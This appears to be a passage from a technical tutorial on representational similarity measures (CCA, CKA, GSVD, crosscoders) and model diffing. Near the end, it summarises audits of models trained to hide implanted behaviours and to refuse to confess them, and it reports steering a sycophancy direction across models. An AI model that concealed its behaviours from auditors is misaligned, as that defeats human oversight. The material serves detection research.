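The first units of the two networks have the same pattern but differ in scale by a factor of three. The second units are equally strong, but the cosine between them is 0.8, so they are about 37 degrees apart. Both first units are uncorrelated with both second units.

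Principal angles compare the two row spaces. The first is the smallest angle between any pattern in A's row space and any pattern in B's. Each later angle is the smallest between patterns perpendicular to those already chosen. To compute the angles, we choose perpendicular patterns of length 1 that span each row space, make them the columns of E_A and E_B, and take the SVD of E_A^T E_B. The singular values are the cosines of the angles, here 1 and 0.8.

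CCA finds weights u and v over the two networks' units that maximise the correlation between u^T A and v^T B. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pattern to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations it finds, called canonical correlations, are the cosines of the principal angles if we first subtract each unit's mean, as Kornblith and colleagues note. In the example, they are again 1 and 0.8. An invertible linear map of either network's units doesn't change the row space, so it doesn't change the correlations.

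The drawback is that a pattern barely above the noise counts as much as one that dominates the layer. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore truncated each matrix before applying CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) has three steps:

1. Take the SVD of each matrix separately and keep enough directions to explain 99% of its variance.
2. Run CCA on what remains.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

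The truncation keeps both patterns in the example, so the score is 0.9. If A's first unit were ten times stronger, it would account for 99.9% of A's variance. The truncation would then drop A's second pattern, which would remove the only disagreement and raise the score to 1.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether a network's accuracy depends on the directions that SVCCA finds. They compared two image classifiers trained from different seeds, then restricted one layer's output to the leading directions without retraining. In a layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

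Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps every pattern but gives the stronger ones more weight. Kornblith and colleagues write the score as

Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i, with α_i = Σ_j |h_i · a_j|,

where ρ_i is a canonical correlation, h_i is the corresponding pattern in A, scaled to length 1, and a_j holds the activations of A's unit j. The score is 0.95 in the example, but 0.90 if the weights come from B, so the order of the networks matters.

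Researchers still combine truncation with CCA. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) warns that CCA can give unreliable directions when applied directly to high-dimensional activations. It compares one layer's responses to an image and to a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy, treating image positions as the units. It scores both the average correlation and whether the weights u and v point the same way. In the early layers of a ResNet-18, the correlation score was about 0.95 and the alignment score only 0.11, so most of the information remained but had moved to other positions. The same two scores could show whether fine-tuning has removed a pattern or only moved it to other units.

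### Scores that include strength

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes strength into account from the start. With centred activations, Kornblith and colleagues define the linear version as

CKA = ‖AB^T‖² / (‖AA^T‖ ‖BB^T‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. They also rewrite it to show how it differs from CCA. Let p_i be the patterns from an SVD of A and λ_i their squared singular values, and let q_j and μ_j be the same for B. Then

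CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (p_i · q_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² Σ μ_j²).

If we set every λ and μ to 1 and the networks have equal rank, CKA becomes the average squared canonical correlation. CKA is therefore a version of CCA that gives strong patterns more weight. In the example, it equals 0.75. Increasing the angle between the two second units from 0 to 90 degrees only lowers it from 0.78 to 0.70, because the first pattern dominates A.

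Williams and colleagues developed shape metrics, which measure the angle that remains between two whole activation matrices after the best rotation:

θ = arccos( sum of the singular values of AB^T / (‖A‖ ‖B‖) ).

Before applying the formula, one can replace each matrix A by (αI + (1 − α)(AA^T)^(−1/2)) A. Setting α = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, while α = 0 whitens it completely, so the formula gives the arccosine of the average canonical correlation. Values in between whiten the matrix partially.

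These metrics satisfy the triangle inequality, unlike one minus the average correlation, which earlier studies had used as a distance. Two networks that are both close to a third therefore can't be far from each other, which matters for clustering. Williams and colleagues tested a regularised version of the older distance and found violations of the inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 pairs of artificial networks.

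### Scale and angle

The table gives each method's result for the example and for two variations. The first variation makes A's first unit ten times stronger, and the second makes the patterns of the two networks' second units perpendicular.

| method | original example | first unit of A × 10 | second patterns perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 |
| SVCCA | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |
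| PWCCA, weights from A | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| CKA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| shape metric, α = 1 | 32° | 43° | 48° |
| exact GSVD, common | one, c² = 0.9 | one, c² = 0.999 | one, c² = 0.9 |
| exact GSVD, distinct | one for each network | one for each network | one for each network |

The GSVD strengths show that the first pattern is stronger in A, which the CCA results do not. However, the strengths are the same whether the second patterns are 37 or 90 degrees apart. CKA and the shape metric respond to differences in both strength and angle, but we can't tell from a drop in the score which kind of difference caused it.

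Joint truncation doesn't reveal the angle between the patterns. If we keep the two leading directions of the original example, the second units' patterns merge into one component with c² = 0.5, as they would at any angle below 90 degrees. To recover the 0.8, we have to apply the component's recipes to the original activations and compare the results, as recommended earlier. That comparison is essentially a CCA-style correlation, so a researcher who uses joint truncation needs both c² and the correlation.

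Applying the same invertible map of the inputs to both networks leaves the GSVD strengths unchanged but can change the canonical correlations. For example, suppose A has the single row (1, 1) and B the single row (1, 0), without centring. Their canonical correlation is the cosine between the two rows, 0.71. Multiplying the first input's activations by ten in both networks raises it to 0.995, but the exact GSVD still gives one distinct component for each network. CCA results therefore depend on how heavily the test set weights each kind of input.

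### Two uses of the same Gram matrices

CKA and the shared-inputs GSVD both start from the Gram matrices K = A^T A and L = B^T B, which record how similarly each network responds to every pair of inputs. In this notation

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The GSVD instead diagonalises both matrices with the same patterns:

K = Σ c_i² x_i x_i^T and L = Σ s_i² x_i x_i^T.

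Substituting these into the numerator of CKA gives

tr(KL) = Σ c_i² s_j² (x_i · x_j)²,

summed over all pairs of components. In the example the common component contributes 144. The pair made of A's distinct component and B's distinct component contributes 10.24, because their patterns overlap even though the GSVD classes them as distinct. The information about the angle is therefore still in X, and someone who reads only the strengths will miss it.

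Kornblith and colleagues went part of the way towards such a decomposition with two image classifiers trained from different seeds. They multiplied each eigenvector of K by L and measured how much L stretched and turned it. The two matrices acted similarly on the leading eigenvectors, but this shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, it had about ten, matching the number of classes. This suggests that a GSVD would find a small common part there, although this analysis took its patterns from one network and a GSVD would choose patterns for both.

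The Riemannian distance, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey, is almost a summary of the GSVD. It is √(Σ log² λ_i), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K⁻¹L after dividing each Gram matrix by its layer's number of units. An eigenvector w of K⁻¹L satisfies Lw = λKw, which is the GSVD's eigenvalue problem with the networks exchanged. For layers of equal width, λ_i is therefore s_i²/c_i², and the distance is zero only if every component is perfectly balanced.

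In the survey, the Riemannian distance ranks first in both tests that include it, but both tests come from the researchers who proposed the distance. It also requires an invertible K, so the layer must have at least as many units as there are inputs, whereas most network comparisons have many more inputs than units. If we centre the activations, K is never invertible, however many units the layer has.

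### When every representation looks the same

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, explains why CCA fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Let A and A′ be any two activation matrices with m units, n inputs and rank n, so that m is at least n. The proof takes three steps:

1. The n columns of A are independent, so we can add m − n more columns to make an invertible square matrix F. We do the same with A′ to get F′.
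2. Set M = F′F⁻¹, which is invertible.
3. Since F⁻¹A consists of the first n columns of the identity matrix, MA equals A′.

An invertible linear map therefore turns any such representation into any other. A score that doesn't change under these maps must have the same value for any two of these representations when each is compared with a third network. Between any two of them, every CCA correlation is 1, and the GSVD gives n common components and no distinct ones.

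The GSVD ratios can still differ when all the canonical correlations are 1, because invertible maps can change the ratios. For example, with two inputs, let A be the identity matrix and let B have rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). Without centring, both canonical correlations are 1, but the ratios c/s are 0.1 and 1.

These ratios are useful only if training determines the relative strengths of patterns. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it largely does. Their reasons are that gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, and that networks trained from different seeds develop similar leading principal components. This favours methods that preserve relative strengths, including CKA and the GSVD, over CCA alone.

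"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" supports CKA with a simple test on ten convolutional networks trained from different seeds. For each layer of one network, the test finds the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time. CCA did so 1.4% of the time when the correlations were averaged and 10.6% when their squares were averaged. The corresponding figures for SVCCA were 9.9% and 15.1%, and PWCCA's accuracy was 11.1%. Guessing among the nine layers would give about 11%.

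CCA sometimes does well on this test. On transformers trained to translate English into German, it found the right layer 85–95% of the time, compared with 74–96% for linear CKA, and both varied with the place in the network. Layer matching would also be a quick first test for a score based on the GSVD.

### Too few inputs or too few units

CCA and CKA give values that are too high when there are few inputs. For two unrelated layers of 512 units whose activations are independent Gaussian noise, standard results give approximately:

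| inputs | average squared canonical correlation | CKA | common components in the exact GSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.56 | 399 |
| 1,025 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The count is 399 instead of 400 because the activations are centred. At 1,025 inputs the GSVD count is correctly zero while both scores are still badly inflated, but the count would also be zero for two networks that agreed almost perfectly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the bias in CKA. Klabunde and colleagues point to a debiased estimator, which matters most when there are fewer inputs than units.

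Observing too few units has the opposite effect. Brain recordings usually cover a small fraction of the neurons in a region. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) modelled the recorded neurons as random mixtures of the full population and calculated how far the eigenvectors of the sample's Gram matrix are from the population's. The leading eigenvectors stay close to the population's, but the weaker ones spread over many directions, which lowers their overlap with the patterns in the other network.

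The bias can even reverse a ranking. Kang and colleagues simulated one model that matched the brain's three strongest patterns and a second that matched the next three, but was closer to the brain overall. With 200 inputs and 30 recorded neurons, the first model scored higher on a version of SVCCA that keeps ten directions. Their correction estimates the population's eigenvalues, assuming that they follow a power law, and uses them to estimate the overlaps. In simulations with two identical populations, it gave a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons, where the raw scores were much lower. For recordings from a visual area of the monkey brain, cut down to 20 of 103 neurons, the corrected similarities were consistently higher than the raw ones, but the true values are unknown.

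With artificial networks we can record every unit, so this bias arises only if we sample units to save computation. The bias would severely affect the exact GSVD. Suppose two layers of 512 units span the same 512-dimensional subspace using different units, and we record 200 units from each. The two 200-dimensional row spaces will generally intersect only at zero, so the number of common components falls from 512 to zero.

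### How far can the scores be trusted?

Klabunde and colleagues compared the published tests of representational similarity measures and concluded that no measure generally outperforms the others. Different measures can give substantially different results for the same pair of models. One benchmark in their survey covers more than 20 measures on image, text and graph models, and none does well on all its tests.

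The survey describes two problems with CKA. When researchers removed principal components from a representation, CKA could remain high even after the model's accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percentage points. Moving the activation vector of a single input far enough in one of two identical representations can also reduce CKA almost to zero, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate. The moved input produces one very large eigenvalue, which dominates the weighted sum.

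The GSVD should handle a single outlying input better. Moving one input changes A by a matrix of rank 1, with or without centring, so the number of common components changes by at most one. When the generalised singular values are listed in order, each new value lies between the old values on either side of its position. The outlier can therefore produce one extreme component without pushing the whole list towards zero or infinity, although the patterns may still change.

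### Which method for which pair of models?

For two networks trained from different seeds, CCA after truncation seems the better starting point, because we mainly want to know which patterns they share, and the agreement will be close but never exact. The exact GSVD would miss such agreement, and joint truncation would hide how close it is. The GSVD is useful as a second step, to check whether a pattern with a high canonical correlation is equally strong in both networks. It is less useful in the last hidden layer, where even identical output probabilities do not determine the ratios.

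The GSVD is less useful for comparing two different architectures. It can compare layers of different widths, but so can CCA and CKA. Its ratios are also harder to interpret, because a ResNet and a vision transformer normalise their activations differently. Dividing each matrix by its overall size doesn't correct for differences between individual patterns. CKA with a shuffled baseline is more practical for ranking many pairs, and a shape metric is safer for clustering them. CCA can identify the patterns two architectures share without comparing how strong those patterns are in each.

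The GSVD is most useful for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning may strengthen or weaken existing patterns. If fine-tuning triples the strength of a pattern without changing its direction, the canonical correlation stays at 1. CKA would usually fall, but wouldn't show which pattern was responsible. *RL's Razor* (2025) studies forgetting during reinforcement learning, using CKA and a variant limited to inputs that are near neighbours in both models. A decomposition could add detail to such studies. The shared-units GSVD also works when the two models are given different inputs, whereas CCA and CKA normally need paired inputs. However, a difference between the inputs can then look like a difference between the models.

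Other methods can show much of what the GSVD shows. Generalised contrastive PCA solves the same eigenvalue problem, so its results contain the same ratios. If both models were given the same inputs and their units still correspond, we can also subtract one activation matrix from the other and take an ordinary SVD of the difference. This orders the changes by absolute size, so a weak pattern that fine-tuning has tripled may come far down the list. The GSVD would give that pattern a ratio of 3, but it can give equally large ratios to patterns that are mostly noise.

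## Is a common direction a shared feature?

A common direction isn't necessarily a shared feature, because a layer can represent far more features than the GSVD has components. The number of components is the rank of the stacked matrices, so two layers of 512 units give at most 1,024. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model, which is far more than the number of dimensions in its layers.

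### More features than units

Superposition works because most inputs involve only a few features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features stored as five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2, which is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

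A nonlinear function such as ReLU can remove much of this interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variance of both, while every linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many units are needed to store m possible features when at most k are active on any input. To read every feature linearly, k² log m units are enough, up to a constant that depends on the permitted error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units. Reading the features nonlinearly takes only about k log(m/k) units.

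Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction in which a layer writes a feature from the direction that best reads it. Each writing direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' reading directions, but the writing directions can lie close together. The GSVD allows less freedom. With shared inputs, u_i^T A = c_i x_i^T, so the same recipe u_i both writes and reads a component, and the recipes within a network must be exactly perpendicular. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains a similar limit for linear networks, which can represent at most as many features as they have units.

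### Three features in two units

Two networks can span the same plane and use entirely different features. Suppose both have this activation matrix, which places six photographs at the corners of a regular hexagon:

| | cat | car | tree | dog | boat | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In each network, the next layer has three units, each with its own direction d of length 1. Each unit computes ReLU(2 d·h − 1), where h is the activation vector. In the first network, the three directions point at the cat, the tree and the boat. The photograph that d points at gives 2 − 1 = 1. Its two neighbours, 60 degrees away, give 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the other three give negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero. The first network therefore detects cats, trees and boats. In the second network, the directions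 point at the car, the dog and the house, so it detects those.

The GSVD returns two common components with c² = 0.5, because the matrices are identical. But the networks have no feature in common, if a feature is something that the later layers use. An ordinary SVD doesn't identify the features either, because both singular values are √3, so any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as the singular vectors.

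Two networks can also hold the same features without having all their directions in common. For example, two networks might each be given three photographs, of a cat, a car and a tree. The first network stores the three features 120 degrees apart, so its rows are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). The second puts cat and tree at opposite ends of unit 1 and gives car its own unit, so its rows are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). ReLU readouts can recover all three features exactly from either network, but the stacked matrix has rank 3, so the GSVD gives one common component and one distinct component for each network.

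### Matching features across models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to recover the features themselves. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained separately on different language models:

1. They ran the same text through both models and paired each SAE feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most.
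2. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using SVCCA, with random pairings as a baseline.

For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. In two smaller models, 24 emotion-related features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

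The pairing did not use the decoder directions, so their agreement is evidence that some features have similar relations to one another in both models. But typically only about 20% of the pairs remained after the second step, and the result provides little evidence about the rest.

There are too few matched features to use as the columns of a GSVD. The two Gemma layers have 2,304 and 3,584 units, so we would need at least 5,888 pairs, but 20% of a 16,384-feature dictionary is only about 3,300. With only 3,300 pairs, all 2,304 dimensions of the smaller model would be common by the rank formula, whatever the features are.

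SAE features also need checking before we treat them as features of the network. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds can learn quite different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

For each class of image, Kondapaneni and colleagues split the photographs into patches and factor one network's activations on the patches into ten concepts, each with a strength for every patch. They then fit a sparse linear regression to predict those strengths from the other network's activations, which avoids matching two dictionaries. A concept's similarity is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

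They tested this by planting a difference between two ResNet-18 classifiers, which they trained on bird photographs with a small pink square added to some of the images. For the first network, the square appeared only on common eiders, with a probability of 70%, so it helped identify them. For the second, it appeared on half the images of every class and was useless. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The first network had a concept for the pink square, and that concept's similarity to the second network was about zero, while two other concepts had high similarity. This pair of networks would make a good first test for the GSVD, because we know how they should differ.

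Their comparison of real networks shows how two networks can partly share a concept. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction of this concept from a ViT-S responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. The two networks agree on many gym photographs, so a common component could easily cover both responses and hide the difference between them.

### Crosscoders and the GSVD

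A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry, called a latent, has a single activity for each input but a separate decoder direction in each model. If Z holds the activities, the crosscoder approximates the activation matrices as

A ≈ D_A Z and B ≈ D_B Z.

The GSVD has the same form, A = (UC) X^T and B = (VS) X^T, with X^T in place of Z. The i-th columns of UC and VS have lengths c_i and s_i. Researchers sort crosscoder latents by their relative decoder norm, ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖). For a GSVD component, this would be c_i / (c_i + s_i), which is 1 for a component that only A has, 0.5 for one with c_i = s_i, and 0 for one that only B has.

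The main difference is that a crosscoder can have many more latents than units, with only a few active at once, and their directions need not be perpendicular. This lets it represent features in superposition. However, its results depend on training, and those from early crosscoders contained systematic errors about which latents belonged to only one model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied these errors in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder classed 3,176 latents as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them were not specific to it. The training penalty, f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for a latent with activity f, explains why:

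- **Complete shrinkage.** If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction all the way to zero. The concept then remains in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.
- **Latent decoupling.** A shared latent with two directions of length 1 costs 2f. One base-only latent and one chat-only latent with the same activity cost f + f, which is the same, so the crosscoder has no reason to prefer the shared version.

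The GSVD has no such penalty, but it makes an error much like decoupling when it assigns two nearly parallel patterns to different networks.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active across a batch. Under this limit, splitting a concept into two latents uses two places instead of one. Most of the latents classed as chat-only in this crosscoder were in fact specific to the chat model.

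They then tested whether these latents affected behaviour by adding the latents' chat directions to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The half of the selected latents ranked most chat-specific by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap in output probabilities near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, this ranking failed to identify the latents that mattered. The whole BatchTopK dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so it did not capture a substantial part of the difference between the models.

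Crosscoders also tend to favour shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models. This is a serious problem when studying narrow fine-tuning, which may change behaviour a lot while changing the activations only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80% of the latents for differences and adds a loss that trains these latents to predict the change in activations on their own. Its training data include replies from both models, which helps reveal what fine-tuning changed.

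The method found latents that affected the fine-tuned behaviour in all 10 models tested, while an earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents found them in 6. The evidence was weaker for one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, because steering had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In a control with two identical copies of a model, the relative decoder norms of the reserved latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

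A latent that the method assigns to the fine-tuned model may still affect the original model's output. One model had learned false facts about baking through fine-tuning. Adding the corresponding direction to the original model's activations made that model also agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model could apparently respond to this direction before fine-tuning made it active.

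### A shift that centring removes

Some effects of fine-tuning are visible without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted each original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version. They used middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences at each token position. They then translated the averages into tokens, and also added them to the model's activations to see what it would write. For a model trained on the false baking facts, the top tokens included "culinary".

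An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

A standard GSVD could miss this signal completely. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation vector, so that b_j = a_j + δ for every input j. The second model's mean is then also larger by δ, and subtracting each model's own mean gives

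b_j − mean(b) = a_j − mean(a).

The centred matrices are identical, so every component has c² = 0.5 and the GSVD shows no change. CCA and CKA would not detect the shift either, because they also centre the activations.

How much of a shift centring removes depends on how we compute the means. If the shift is 3δ at the first token and δ at the second, subtracting one mean for both positions leaves δ and −δ, while subtracting a separate mean at each position removes the shift completely.

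We can keep the signal by subtracting the original model's mean from both matrices. A then has mean zero and B has mean δ. With shared units and n inputs,

BB^T = AA^T + n δδ^T.

If AA^T is invertible, we can solve the eigenvalue problem BB^T w = λ AA^T w, where λ is now s²/c²:

1. Substituting for BB^T gives (λ − 1) AA^T w = n (δ·w) δ.
2. If w is perpendicular to δ, the right-hand side is zero and λ = 1, so the component is balanced.
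3. Otherwise AA^T w must be a multiple of δ. The component's pattern is itself a multiple of AA^T w, so it points exactly along δ.

The GSVD therefore returns one unbalanced component, with the right direction. Its ratio is λ = 1 + δ^T Σ⁻¹ δ, where Σ = AA^T/n is the original covariance. If Σ = diag(4, 1), a shift of (0, 1) gives λ = 2 and c² = 1/3. A shift of (1, 0) gives λ = 1.25 and c² = 0.44, because the activations already vary more in that direction. Subtracting the two means gives δ with much less computation, and the GSVD adds only the size of δ relative to the normal variation.

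The researchers also reset this direction to the original model's values, which made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. Two of the three models became better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests that they had overfitted. Adding an equal amount of ordinary text to the training data largely stopped the agent from identifying the subject, and broad chat training left little or no trace. We therefore shouldn't expect the 91% success rate, which applies to narrow fine-tuning, to hold for ordinary training.

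### Truncating the difference between weights

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* and an accompanying post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, describe a 2026 audit method that applies an ordinary SVD to the changes in a model's weights. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, keeps only the largest singular component of each difference matrix, and adds this component to the original weights. An investigator then questions the modified model.

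The test used *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess to them. The truncated models answered 15 general prompts, and an AI investigator made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85–98% of cases for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but in only 18–38% for models trained on example conversations.

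The post suggests that the largest component contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training against confessing. The success rates are consistent with this but don't establish it. A simpler explanation for the gap between the two groups is that, before the training against confessing, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and conversation-trained models only 10.5%, so removing that training would help much more in the first group.

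On a separate model trained to exploit 52 biases, the investigator found none of the biases using one component and three using either two or three components. AuditBench may be an easy test, because its models are narrow fine-tunes with implanted behaviours.

The method is still a good example of using a linear decomposition without interpreting its directions. The researchers don't have to say what the leading component represents, because they can run the truncated model and see what it does.

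### Where to look

The best argument for the GSVD is that it could help locate a changed feature, even when the features are in superposition. In the earlier example, three features are stored 120 degrees apart in two units, and one feature is active on each input. Without centring, AA^T is 1.5 times the identity matrix. If fine-tuning triples the activity of one feature with direction d, its squared activity rises from 1 to 9, so BB^T = AA^T + 8dd^T. This has the same form as the constant shift, so the shared-units GSVD gives one unbalanced component that points exactly along d, with λ = 1 + 8/1.5, or about 6.3.

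Now suppose that fine-tuning triples both the cat and car features, whose directions are d₁ and d₂. The unbalanced components point along d₁ − d₂ and d₁ + d₂, with λ = 9 and about 3.7 respectively, and neither is a feature. In a larger layer, if the features' activities were uncorrelated and nothing else changed, the GSVD would identify the subspace spanned by the changed features, but not the individual features.

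Interpreting the first of these components, d₁ − d₂, as a concept would be misleading. The cat photograph has the largest value along it, the tree has zero and the car has the most negative value. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring inputs would call it a cat direction and miss that moving along it also suppresses the car feature.

Finding the subspace could nevertheless save work. The shared-units GSVD needs no training and no choice of dictionary size or sparsity. For a layer with 4,096 units, the main step is an eigenvalue problem for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which an ordinary computer can solve. By comparison, *Delta-Crosscoder* trains on about 200 million tokens. A researcher could run the GSVD at every layer, find where the ratios differ most from those of a control, and train a crosscoder there. Real fine-tuning will alter many features slightly, though, and nobody has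 tested whether this approach would find behaviourally important changes more efficiently.

Other methods that take little compute can also be tried first. *Diff Mining* looks for the fine-tuning objective in differences between the two models' output scores on a fixed dataset. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model identified differences in behaviour about as well as an SAE-based one. If we only want to know how the models behave differently, comparing their outputs may be enough. The GSVD is more useful if we also want to know where in the network the difference arises.

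### When is it reasonable to say "feature"?

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Showing that a property can be read from the activations supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour. Three kinds of evidence together would justify calling a common direction a "feature".

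The direction should be stable across inputs and training seeds. To test stability across inputs, we can split them into two halves, run the GSVD on each, and apply the resulting linear combinations of neurons to a third set of inputs. The component's activations should be nearly the same both times. Rerunning the GSVD on the same matrices would not test this, because it would return the same answer apart from ties and rounding. The component should also reappear when we replace either network with one trained from a different seed. If only the subspace reappears, we should report a shared subspace rather than a single direction.

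The proposed meaning should also predict activations on held-out data in both networks. A direction labelled "cat" should respond to new photographs of cats, but not much to photographs of cars or empty streets. We need to check inputs across the whole range of scores, not just the highest, because Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can have the same top images but unrelated strengths on all the others.

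Finally, altering the direction should change both networks' behaviour in the same way. With shared inputs, the GSVD gives a vector u for the first network and v for the second, so we can add a suitable multiple of each to its network's activations and compare the outputs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They fitted a linear map between the models' activations, steered one model with a latent's direction and the other with the mapped version, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. In a separate test, they used the crosscoder's shared latents to translate a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, and it made Qwen sycophantic too.

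We should remove the direction as well as add it, because steering alone can't show that both networks rely on it. The baking example shows that a model can respond to a direction that it doesn't normally use. The removal also needs a fairer control than a random vector, which may lie where the later layers ignore it and so have almost no effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used the difference between two of the original model's activation vectors, which is more likely to lie in directions that the model uses.
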